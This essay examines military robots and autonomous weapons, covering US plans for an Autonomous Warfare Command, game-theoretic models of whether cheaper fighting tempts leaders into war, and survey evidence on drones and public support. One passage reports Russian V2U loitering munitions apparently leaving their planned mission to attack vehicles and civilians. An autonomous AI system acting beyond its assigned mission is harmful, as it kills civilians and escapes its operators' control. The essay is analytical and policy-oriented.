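# Who Robot Armies Would Fight For, and Whether They Make War More Attractive to Leaders

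## What are military robots for, and who commands them today?

A military robot is a machine that does part of a soldier's work with nobody aboard. It may scout, carry ammunition, clear mines or kill. Armies have had such machines since the Second World War, mostly in small numbers and for special jobs. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies made small flying drones an everyday weapon. By late 2026, the United States was planning a high command for robotic and autonomous systems.

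Armies have always needed many people, who can refuse orders, desert, or turn on the government that armed them. They can also die in numbers that voters notice. A leader who fought with robots would avoid some of these problems, depending on how many people the robots still needed.

The question has three parts. The first is whose goals the machines serve. A soldier's or machine's principal is the person or body whose orders or interests it should serve. A soldier may have several principals at once, such as a commander, an elected government and a constitution. A machine only follows its software, so anyone who writes, updates or controls that software could become its principal in practice. The second part is whether a leader gains more from fighting abroad when fewer of the country's own people die. The third part concerns rule at home, where governments have so far depended on soldiers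 and police willing to act against their fellow citizens.

### How much a person still decides

Most of the machines in use are remotely piloted drones, which have nobody aboard. The typical one in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes as a small, cheap quadcopter that sends live video to its operator and explodes on its target.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. This is close to the Pentagon's definition. A missile that steers itself to a point its crew picked does not qualify, because the crew chose the target.

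An automated force is a military or police force in which machines do most of the work that soldiers did, whatever the degree of human supervision. The term describes a whole force, while "autonomous" describes a weapon. A country could own a few thousand autonomous weapons and still send half a million infantry to the front, or it could build a force of machines with very few people and require one of them to approve every shot. The number of people in a force may matter more to the politics of war and rule than how autonomous its weapons are.

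Specialists classify human supervision by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to strike it and striking. With a person in the loop, the machine may propose a target but someone must approve the attack. One example is the American Maven Smart System. According to Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, its software searches satellite images and radar for possible targets, recommends some of them and ranks courses of action, and an officer then decides whether to authorise a strike.

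Such approval can be cursory. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that a system named Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as possible militants. Officers told the outlets that they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name and often checked only that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account and has called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, a person approved every strike but exercised almost no judgement in doing so.

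With a person on the loop, the machine attacks unless someone stops it. In automatic mode, the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which has defended ships since 1980, detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself, because a crew would react too slowly. A sailor watches and can order it to hold fire. Navies have used this arrangement for decades, though in a narrow setting where nearly everything that flies fast at a warship is hostile.

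When humans are out of the loop, they cannot intervene after launch. Vision of Humanity gives the example of Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into). An onboard chip identifies targets, and the drone has no operator link once airborne. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission, formed a holding pattern and coordinated attacks on vehicles and civilians. The report is second-hand and describes an enemy weapon, and outside observers can hardly tell whether a drone abandoned its mission or followed a program its makers had not disclosed.

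A weapon can also switch from remote control to autonomy in mid-flight. Ukraine's Saker Scout recognises 64 types of Russian military equipment and can carry out a strike alone after it loses its GPS or radio signal. This makes it hard to count the "autonomous weapons" in an arsenal, because whether a pilot controls an aircraft may depend on how heavily its signals are being jammed.

### What states want from them, and what critics suspect

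The plainest official purpose of military robots is to lose fewer soldiers. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that deals with commercial technology firms, promises in *Autonomous Warfare* to put machines where troops would otherwise be in danger. It also promises to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass", which is a different aim, because a military could pursue mass while sending just as many of its own people to fight.

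Fielding robots in large numbers appeals most to a side with fewer soldiers. The Australian Army Research Centre, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian operators, describes drones as critical to Ukraine's search for an asymmetric edge over Russian forces. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the team preparing his new command the name Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army beat the French with the longbow. Vincent (2026) adds in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France went on to win the war.

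Officials mention cost in almost every statement. The American LUCAS attack drone, which engineers copied from Iran's Shahed, costs about US$35,000, according to the Royal Australian Air Force. In the war between the United States and Iran that began in 2026, American forces have had to fire hundreds of expensive interceptors at Iranian missiles and drones, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*. Officers compare what each side spends to destroy the other's weapons, which they call the "cost exchange". A defender who uses costly missiles can shoot down every cheap drone and still lose that exchange.

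Commanders also want speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI systems had cut to seconds some processes that "used to take hours and sometimes days". Vision of Humanity connects this to the 900 strikes that American forces made in the first 12 hours of the Iran war. Jamming is another reason to use robots, and perhaps the strongest reason to make them autonomous, because a remotely piloted drone is useless once it loses its radio link, while the Saker Scout can continue. A state that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to let software make the final decision, whereas human pilots would be enough if it wanted only low cost or large numbers.

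A shortage of recruits is another motive for using robots. In its August 2024 budget request, Japan's defence ministry presented drones, warships with smaller crews and AI surveillance of bases as ways to cope with too few volunteers. This motive matters to the politics of war because, unlike the wish to avoid casualties, it concerns people whom the state cannot persuade to serve.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would make it easier for political leaders to resort to force, and that dictators could use them against their own people without fearing that their troops would turn on them. No government lists either as a purpose of its military robots, but the argument is about the weapons' effects, whatever their intended purpose. A leader who bought robots only to save soldiers' lives could still use them to crush protests.

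The other suspicion concerns money. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which previously received roughly $226 million. Inside Government Contracts, a law blog, puts the total at nearly $74 billion, including all drone and counter-drone lines. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that two suppliers, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, will co-direct Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich.

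In Ukraine, commercial interests extend to the front line. In *Drone Wars*, the British politician Tugendhat describes a scheme that gives units six points for hitting an infantryman, forty for a tank and fifty for a rocket battery, which they can spend on more drones in an online marketplace. He also reports, citing Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, that some units charge Western defence firms a fee to operate the firms' drones in battle. The firms receive combat data that no test range can supply. All this shows that companies profit from the shift and have access to those who direct it, but not that profit caused it. Ukraine was fighting for survival and hardly needed companies to persuade it.

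### How far deployment has gone

Ukraine and Russia are far ahead of everyone else in using military robots. CNAS reports that observers judged a Ukrainian brigade mostly by its Western tanks, armoured carriers and artillery until 2023, and that drones have since become the most important weapon on the battlefield. Vision of Humanity reports that drone strike events worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, and that about four in five of all events since 2018 were part of the war between Ukraine and Russia. It puts Ukraine's production capacity at nearly five million drones in 2025.

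The economist Noah Smith gives a higher figure in *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He writes that Ukraine uses around 60,000 first-person-view drones a day. At that rate, it would use about 22 million a year, more than four times the reported production capacity for 2025. Either output has grown extremely fast, or the daily figure is too high or describes a peak.

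Nearly all of this is remote piloting. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, has claimed only that the country has "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices. Ground robots mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Fried, in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, found both armies using wheeled and tracked robots for these jobs and to deliver spare parts, while the few armed types had only a marginal effect. Vision of Humanity has since reported the first capture of an enemy position by uncrewed systems alone. This shows a ground robot doing a job for which armies have always needed infantry, though one capture does not overturn Fried's judgement.

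China is harder to assess. At its parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed combat drones, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged ground robots. This proves that China can build them, but not how many it fields. In the *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Hegseth asserted that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. He did not break the number down by country, and he was arguing for a new office and faster purchases.

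The same memorandum acknowledges that the United States has been slow to field such machines at scale. The Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to put uncrewed systems into every division by the end of 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, the Air Force and Navy are developing semi-autonomous aircraft to fly beside crewed fighters, and the Navy already watches Middle Eastern waters with uncrewed boats. But Scripps News reports that shortly before Hegseth announced his drone command, the Army ordered a battalion in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to become ordinary infantry again, and a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked why.

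### Project Agincourt and the planned command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, on 30 September 2026 at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be a combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run American operations for a region of the world or for a function across all the services. Its leader would hold four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. The target date for the command is 1 October 2027.

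The idea grew quickly. In April, the general responsible for Latin America set up a smaller body of the same name, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth then promised Congress a "sub-unified" command, which MeriTalk describes as a joint headquarters inside an existing combatant command. The September plan would put the command a level higher and give it what he calls "service-like authorities", powers over people, money and equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force.

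Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, which does not exist yet. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They report directly to Hegseth. MeriTalk reports that in an October 2026 letter they proposed tying robotics companies directly to military units and using competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to drop. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth also named combat, "when possible", as a testing ground. If the Pentagon uses combat to learn what to buy, it will learn faster when there is fighting. That creates an incentive to fight, though nobody in the Pentagon has suggested fighting for that reason.

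The services have started to follow. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and autonomous units across aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineering. He wants autonomous combat vehicles and breaching machines in the field by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth said in October that each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

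Accounts differ on how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs statutory authorisation. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days, citing Space Command, which Donald Trump re-established in 2019. That precedent makes its reading more persuasive on whether the president can create the command. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers may well need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has included a similar command, with more limited purchasing authority, in its draft of the annual defence bill, but the House has not.

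Money is a separate obstacle. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that the bill's passage was in doubt. By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as uncertain too. West and Strasiser had signed a memo on 30 November calling for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027. If Congress passed nothing, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So some version of the command could probably open on time, but with fewer powers than Hegseth described and a smaller budget.

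### From head of state to operator

In an ordinary chain of command, orders start with the head of state or government and pass through the defence minister to senior commanders, then down through smaller units to the person who fires. In the United States, they go from the president to the defence secretary to the combatant commander. The Army, Navy and Air Force are largely outside this chain and instead recruit, train and equip the forces that combatant commanders use. A drone operator is at the bottom of the same chain as a rifleman. At every level, a person can question an order, delay it or refuse it as unlawful.

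Robots leave this chain of command in place for now, but people outside it make decisions that affect how the weapons behave in the field. For example, the director of the office that Hegseth created in June 2026 to manage uncrewed systems sets safety standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt the fielding of any system. The director cannot order a system into battle, since the memorandum states that the director's authority over other organisations' staff "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

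AutoWarCom would narrow that separation. Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", and the mission he has approved covers both building uncrewed capabilities and delivering "persistent combat power". Other parts of the plan spread control out. West and Strasiser want each regional commander to choose a mix of machines to suit the theatre, and most purchasing money will probably stay with the services, according to the National Law Review. On these terms the new commander would be a powerful supplier and adviser but would not control every American robot. Companies also have influence through the software they supply and the conditions they attach to it. The Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic fell out over such conditions in 2026.

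No armed force today fights without many people. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that Ukraine's results come from "the crew", meaning the soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools around the machines, and that having drones does not by itself create one. American planners seem to agree. In The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, West and Strasiser name the country's sergeants and petty officers, alongside its lead in AI, as the strengths they are building on. Hegseth promised new career paths for "autonomous warfighters" in his speech, and his June memorandum exempts every post in uncrewed systems from hiring freezes and staff cuts.

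The number of machines that one person can direct could change this. Vision of Humanity reports that drone swarms in operational use range from several to several dozen aircraft. In demonstrations, a single soldier has operated more than 200.

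## How would cheaper fighting change a leader's decision to go to war?

A country would lose less by fighting if robots replaced soldiers who would have died and were not too expensive themselves. Whether its leaders would then start more wars depends partly on how this changes negotiations, since each side can usually get part of what it wants without fighting. It also depends on who inside the country used to bear the losses of war.

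### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both sides would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without a war. His answer starts from a model in which countries A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also causes losses of a to A and b to B. These include lives, money and anything else a country minds losing, measured against the value of the prize.

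A can therefore expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − a, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b, since B then keeps more than 1 − p − b. The deals that give A between p − a and p + b are the bargaining range, the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The width of the range is a + b, the sum of the two sides' costs.

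Fearon illustrates this with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose that A buys robots and its cost of fighting falls to $5. Fighting is now worth $45 to A and still $30 to B. The bargaining range has narrowed, but any split that gives A between $45 and $70 is still better for both sides than fighting. If they always settle in the middle of the range, A's share rises from $50 to $57.50. As long as both sides know each other's costs and chances of winning, cheaper fighting shifts the deal in A's favour without giving either side a reason to fight. Fearon adds that a range of deals would exist even if war cost the leaders nothing, provided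 that both disliked gambling with what was at stake.

The result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks they usually can, and points out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The result also assumes that neither leader is so fond of risk that they would prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments still go to war under these assumptions, and robots could affect both: governments have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

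### When one side has to guess the other's costs

Fearon also analyses a case in which A makes a single demand and B must accept it or fight. The example below is a simple version of that model, with illustrative numbers. Both countries know A's chance of winning, p, and A's cost of war, a. Only B knows its own cost, b. A knows only that b is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C.

Suppose that A demands p + d, where d is what it asks for beyond its odds of winning. B would keep 1 − p − d by accepting and could expect 1 − p − b from fighting, so it fights whenever b is smaller than d. The chance of that is d/C. A larger demand brings A more if B gives in, but it also makes war more likely. A's average result is

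(1 − d/C)(p + d) + (d/C)(p − a).

This is highest when d equals (C − a)/2. A's best demand is therefore p + (C − a)/2, and the chance of war is (C − a)/(2C). Both formulas hold if a is at most C. If a is greater, A's best demand is p, which B always accepts.

In the table, automation cuts a country's costs to a quarter of what they were.

| Who automates | A's cost (a) | B's highest possible cost (C) | A's demand | Chance of war |
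|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | p + 0.1 | 25% |
| Only A | 0.05 | 0.4 | p + 0.175 | about 44% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.1 | p + 0.025 | 25% |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.1 | p | 0% |

When only A automates, war would cost it less, so it demands more, and the chance of war rises from 25% to about 44%. With a prize of $100 and an even chance of winning a war, A would ask for $67.50 instead of $60. Despite the higher risk of war, A would come out ahead, averaging about $57.70 after war costs instead of $52.50.

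If B's costs fall in the same proportion, the chance of war returns to 25%. A still has little to fear from a refusal, but B is now more willing to refuse, so A asks for less. In this model, the risk rises only when the saving goes to the demanding side alone. If only B automates, A asks for no more than its odds of winning, and there is no war.

Fearon proves a more general version, in which A's beliefs about B's costs can take many forms and the chance of war is above zero once A's own costs are low enough. But such a model can only show how often wars would happen, because whether A and B fight at a particular time depends on B's costs, which A cannot see. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

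A cannot learn how much a war would hurt B by asking. A country that dreads war would get better terms by pretending not to, so every B would give the same answer. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To convince an opponent, a government has to do something that a less determined government would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its troops. Fearon notes that such signals can raise the risk of war.

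The finding that two-sided savings are harmless depends on what the two countries are uncertain about. In the example, they agree on who would probably win. Suppose instead that each believes it has a 65% chance of winning the $100 dispute. If fighting costs each of them $20, each expects $45 from a war. Those expectations total $90, so some split of the $100 can still satisfy both. If A's cost falls to $5, the total rises to $105, and if both costs fall to $5, it rises to $120. No split can satisfy both countries in either case. When both sides are too confident, peace depends on their combined cost of fighting being high enough, however that cost is divided between them.

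Fearon doubts that fully rational governments would continue to disagree so widely, because each should realise that the other may know something it does not. But he accepts that analysts with the same facts could disagree about what a new technology would do in battle, because battles are complicated. Governments also hide their strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Autonomous weapons seem likely to cause such disagreements, because few have been used in battle and much of their quality depends on software, which foreign observers cannot judge by looking at the weapons.

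The problem of trust concerns power more than cost. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in the balance of power can make bargaining fail. A country that is about to become much stronger may promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. According to Fearon, German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of the Russian army. A government that expected a neighbour to field a large automated force within three years could reason the same way, even if fighting were no cheaper for it.

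### The leader's share of the costs

Fearon modeled each country as a single person who suffers the harm from any war they start. He left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such leaders were very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli built their model around them in *Political Bias and War* (2007).

They define political bias as the ratio of a leader's share of the gains from war to their share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would receive 10% of the gains and bear 5% of the risk has a bias of 2. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the whole country would. The gains can include fame, power or re-election as well as money. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if an elected leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

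In the simplest case, two countries are equally rich, have equal chances of winning and cannot pay each other to keep the peace. A leader then attacks only if

bias > 1 + 2 × (cost of war ÷ gain from victory).

The cost here is the share of its wealth that a country loses by fighting, whether it wins or not. The gain is the share of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. If war costs each country 10% of its wealth and the winner takes 40% of the loser's, a leader will attack only if their bias is above 1.5. If robots halved the cost, a bias above 1.25 would be enough.

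The threatened country could offer money or territory instead of fighting. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents a war, provided that the recipient then keeps the peace. Biased leaders are harder to satisfy. With the figures above, an unbiased leader would pay up to 10% of the country's wealth to avoid a war, which is enough to buy off an aggressor with a bias of up to 3. If the cost of war halves for both countries, that limit falls to about 1.67. War would then hurt the threatened country less, so it would offer less, and fewer aggressors would accept. With biased leaders, therefore, lowering the cost of war for both sides can lead to wars that payments would otherwise have prevented, even when both leaders know everything about each other's strength.

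When nobody can enforce the peace, a payment can also fail by making the recipient strong enough to attack. In one of the paper's examples, an aggressor with a bias of 4 receives 10% of its neighbour's wealth, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and then attacks. A payment of 8% would hardly have changed the odds and would have kept the peace. Automated forces would probably make this problem worse, because a government can turn money into machines faster than it can recruit and train an army.

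Automation can also change the bias itself, but only if it changes the leader's share of the losses from war. If robots halved every loss, for leader and public alike, the bias would not change. More plausibly, they would replace one kind of loss with another. Imagine a war in which a country loses 100 units, 60 in soldiers' lives and 40 in money. With robots, it loses 10 in lives and 60 in money. These figures, and those for the two leaders below, are invented.

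An elected president who worries about voters feels 10% of the human cost and 2% of the financial cost. When robots do the fighting, the president's burden falls from 6.8 units to 2.2, or from 6.8% of the country's total costs to about 3.1%. If the president would receive 5% of the gains, the president's bias rises from about 0.7 to 1.6. A dictator who cares little about dead soldiers but treats the treasury as his own feels 2% of the human cost and 10% of the financial cost. Robots raise his burden from 5.2 units to 6.2. If he would take 10% of the gains, his bias falls from about 1.9 to 1.1.

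On these assumptions, robots make war most tempting to leaders whom casualties used to restrain. A ruler who never lost much from casualties has less to gain from avoiding them, and may even dislike having to buy the robots. How much a ruler loses from casualties depends on whose support that ruler needs.

### Wars that settle less

In Jackson and Morelli's model, leaders know in advance how strong each side is. Real governments often learn this by fighting, and Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that robots would make fighting a worse way to learn it. His theory covers both remotely piloted drones and more automated forces, because it depends on whether people are on the battlefield.

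Gartzke argues that rich societies, which have plenty of machines and relatively few workers, place a high value on their soldiers' lives. Fighting with machines spares them much of the loss they would suffer in war, even if the machines are expensive. Their leaders also have less need to win political support before they act. Gartzke therefore expects them to use force more often, in places they would once have considered too dangerous or too unimportant. He expects rivals who both have such forces to skirmish almost continuously, with a risk that one skirmish will grow into a larger war.

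But a government that sends its own citizens to fight shows that it cares about the outcome. If it sends robots, its opponent cannot tell whether it would do anything more, and may suspect that it chose to fight only because it had little to lose. The opponent then has a reason to hold out, so Gartzke expects automated wars to be less decisive and to last longer. The argument fits Fearon's account of signals, in which an action is convincing only if a less determined government would have been unwilling to take it.

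Wars can drag on for reasons other than uncertainty about resolve. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* shows that two sides may fight for a long time without making serious offers, because whoever accepts an offer reveals that it might have settled for less. Automation could plausibly make such stalemates last longer if it reduces what each side loses while it waits.

According to Gartzke, the side without robots can shoot down machines, but their owner will replace them. To hurt the owner enough to end the war, it has to find people to attack, and there are none on the battlefield. He recalls that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid got President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. Against an army of machines, a commander like Aidid would have to target the enemy's leaders, supply lines, allies or cities. Some weak opponents would give in instead. Gartzke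 therefore thinks one-sided automation may change where wars happen more than how many there are. There might be peace in places where resistance had become hopeless, while the stronger side began to use force in places it used to leave alone.

Even if both sides have robots, the temptation to attack civilians remains. If one robot army destroys the other, the loser still has its people and factories, and it can refuse to surrender while it builds more machines. The winner can accept modest terms, bomb the factories or threaten the population. Gartzke compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which bombing alone did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States hoped that precise bombing would spare them the losses of trench warfare. When their bombers could not hit military targets reliably, they turned to bombing cities.

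Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. Robots clearly spare their owner's soldiers, so a leader can fight with less political preparation. The claim about information is weaker, because machines cost money too, and Gartzke accepts that any costly act reveals some resolve. A country that lost a tenth of its national income in robots would have shown that it cared about the war. The claim about civilians depends on whether the weaker side can reach the stronger side's cities and believes that attacking them would make the enemy give up. Such attacks might instead make a half-hearted government determined to win. Ukraine is not a clear test, because both armies still have many soldiers at the front whom the other side can kill.

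### Third countries, peers and weaker opponents

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses game theory to model a great power's decision about whether to attack a smaller country that another great power might defend. RAND published it in July 2026, but it is a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, so the analysis is older than the publication date suggests.

According to the author, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a country's chances of success, lowering the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. The author regards none of these effects as guaranteed, but each, if it occurred, would make America's competitors slightly more willing to use force against a third country. The political benefits have the least support in the dissertation, since the author's survey of Russians found that robots had no significant effect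 on approval of a military intervention.

The table above shows the saving from the lower economic cost, but better prospects of success affect the decision differently. In Fearon's model, a higher p, the probability that A wins, shifts the bargaining range in A's favour without narrowing it. If B sees the change as clearly as A does, B concedes more and the risk of war stays the same. A third country that might protect B complicates this, because the aggressor must also guess whether it will intervene. An attack that could succeed before help arrives may look attractive even if a long war against both opponents would not.

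This may explain the dissertation's advice that the United States should favour technology that improves its chances of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise over technology that makes the fighting itself cheaper. The aim is to make American promises to defend other countries more credible. A protector that can arrive quickly and win is harder to ignore than one that can afford a long war but may never start it. Fearon's analysis suggests a drawback, though. He gives mobilisation as an example of a signal that is convincing because it is costly, so making it cheaper would make it less convincing. The United States would be better able to keep its promises, but would need another way to show that it intended to.

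In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous weapons to make low-intensity conflicts between countries of similar strength more likely, which could escalate into a wider war. When a country attacks a much weaker one, they expect it to face less protest at home because fewer of its own people would die. Like Gartzke, they think weaker countries might respond with terrorism, assassinations and attacks on civilians.

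These researchers deliberately assume a favourable case, in which autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do. They argue that even then, the number of wars could rise by enough to outweigh the lives saved in each one. Better weapons would make the problem worse, they argue, because a government would need fewer people on the battlefield. They support this with historical and political argument, and do not estimate how many more wars there would be.

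Their distinction fits the worked example fairly well. Against a weak opponent without robots, only one side saves, and the risk of war rises. Between equals who both automate, the savings may cancel out. The example gives less support to their worry about peers, which has to rest on other factors, such as overconfidence, biased leaders or the escalation of small incidents. A technological lead may also be short, as the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone suggests. A country that expected its rivals to catch up would have a reason to use its lead first.

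### Fewer deaths in each war, but perhaps more wars

Critics of this argument doubt that robots would make war cheap. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bogosian replies to a call by Elon Musk and more than 100 experts for a United Nations ban.

Gartzke argues that if a government minds losing a machine as much as losing the soldier it replaced, war is no more attractive than before. If machines fight better than soldiers but cost more, governments may go to war less often, to avoid losing them. As a historical parallel, he cites Britain and Germany, which spent heavily on their battle fleets before 1914, then kept them in port for most of the First World War because they were too valuable to risk.

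This objection applies better to expensive machines than to cheap ones. A government might keep an uncrewed warship in port because it is too valuable to risk, but would hardly hesitate to lose a cheap attack drone such as the American LUCAS. Bogosian also accepts that governments may care far more about dead soldiers than about lost equipment, in which case using robots would make the losses of war easier for them to accept.

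Fear of retaliation may also restrain leaders. A leader who expects missiles or bombs to hit the capital has to count that damage as a cost of war, even if no soldier is in danger. In the worked example, A's cost might then stay at 0.2 instead of falling to 0.05, and the chance of war would not rise. If leaders foresaw the attacks on civilians that Gartzke fears, they could decide against some wars. But a poor country without long-range weapons or allies could not threaten to strike back, and it is also the most likely target of a one-sided robot war.

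The critics' best argument is that robots make defence easier. The last row of the table shows that the risk of war disappears when only the country facing the demand automates, because its opponent knows the country will fight even over small losses. Robots could also deter attacks on a country with too few soldiers to guard its borders. But the same machines can often attack as well as defend, so a neighbour may not know what they are for.

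Bogosian also objects that the case against robots would apply to body armour and army medics, which save soldiers' lives too, yet few people would ban them to make leaders more cautious. He adds that remotely piloted vehicles would protect soldiers as well as autonomous ones do, so a ban on autonomy alone would leave the supposed problem in place. The second point is sound, since the political consequences of fighting depend on who is in danger, not on whether a person or a program picks the target. The comparison with armour and medics is less convincing, because they reduce the losses of an army that still has to send people into battle, while an automated force might hardly need to send anyone.

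Bogosian also thinks that clashes between machines would be easier to settle, because a country can pay for a drone it destroyed but can't bring back a soldier it killed. This is compatible with Gartzke's prediction that rivals would skirmish constantly because no one would die. Small clashes could become more common while each became less likely to escalate, and the theory alone cannot show which effect would be larger.

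For the people who would die, the total number of deaths matters most, and that depends on how many wars there are and how many people each one kills. Bogosian assumes, based on earlier research, that civilians make up half of all casualties. He calculates that robots would increase total casualties only if governments lose more when human armies suffer casualties than when comparable machines are destroyed, and the difference exceeds a third of the total costs of war. If the difference is smaller, robots would save lives overall. He considers either result possible, and expects robots to do more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions.

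A simpler calculation, separate from his, shows that the effect on deaths depends on whether one side or both have robots. Suppose that a typical war kills 50 civilians in total and 25 soldiers on each side. If both sides replaced all their soldiers with machines, each war would kill 50 people instead of 100, and total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. If only one side did so, each war would kill 75 people, and total deaths would rise if the number of wars grew by more than a third. In the worked example, one-sided automation made war about 75% more likely, which would raise expected deaths by about 31%. Two-sided automation left the chance of war unchanged, so expected deaths would fall by half.

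Both calculations assume a fixed number of civilian deaths per war, which is the assumption Gartzke gives most reason to doubt. If two automated armies attacked each other's cities and civilian deaths doubled, each war would again kill 100 people, all of them civilians.

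## What have experiments, wargames and drone campaigns shown?

People who argue that robots would make leaders readier to fight assume that the prospect of dead soldiers holds leaders back now. In a democracy, much of that restraint would have to come from voters. Political scientists use the term "casualty sensitivity" for how far public support for a war falls as the country's own soldiers die.

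Researchers have tested the argument with surveys and wargames, and the record of armed drones since the early 2000s provides a rougher test. Nearly all of this evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, so it applies to autonomous weapons only where the same reasons hold.

### Drones, ground troops and public support

The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke review the older research in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell steeply after the early losses and more slowly as deaths mounted. James Burk found that support for the American mission in Somalia was already falling before the battle in Mogadishu that killed 18 Americans, although the mission is the usual example of support collapsing suddenly after deaths. Other researchers think voters care more about whether a war is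 justified and likely to succeed than about casualties.

Such studies measure opinion during wars that have already begun. To learn whether fear of casualties stops wars from starting, a researcher would need to know which wars leaders considered and rejected, and why. Survey experiments avoid this problem by asking people about an invented war. Participants read news stories that are identical except for a few details, such as the weapon used. Because the researcher assigns the versions at random, any systematic difference in the answers should come from those details.

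*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke 2015) reports an experiment with over 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant read about a planned American attack in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. The attack's aim was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, protect oil shipments or save a government from its internal enemies. Roughly 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

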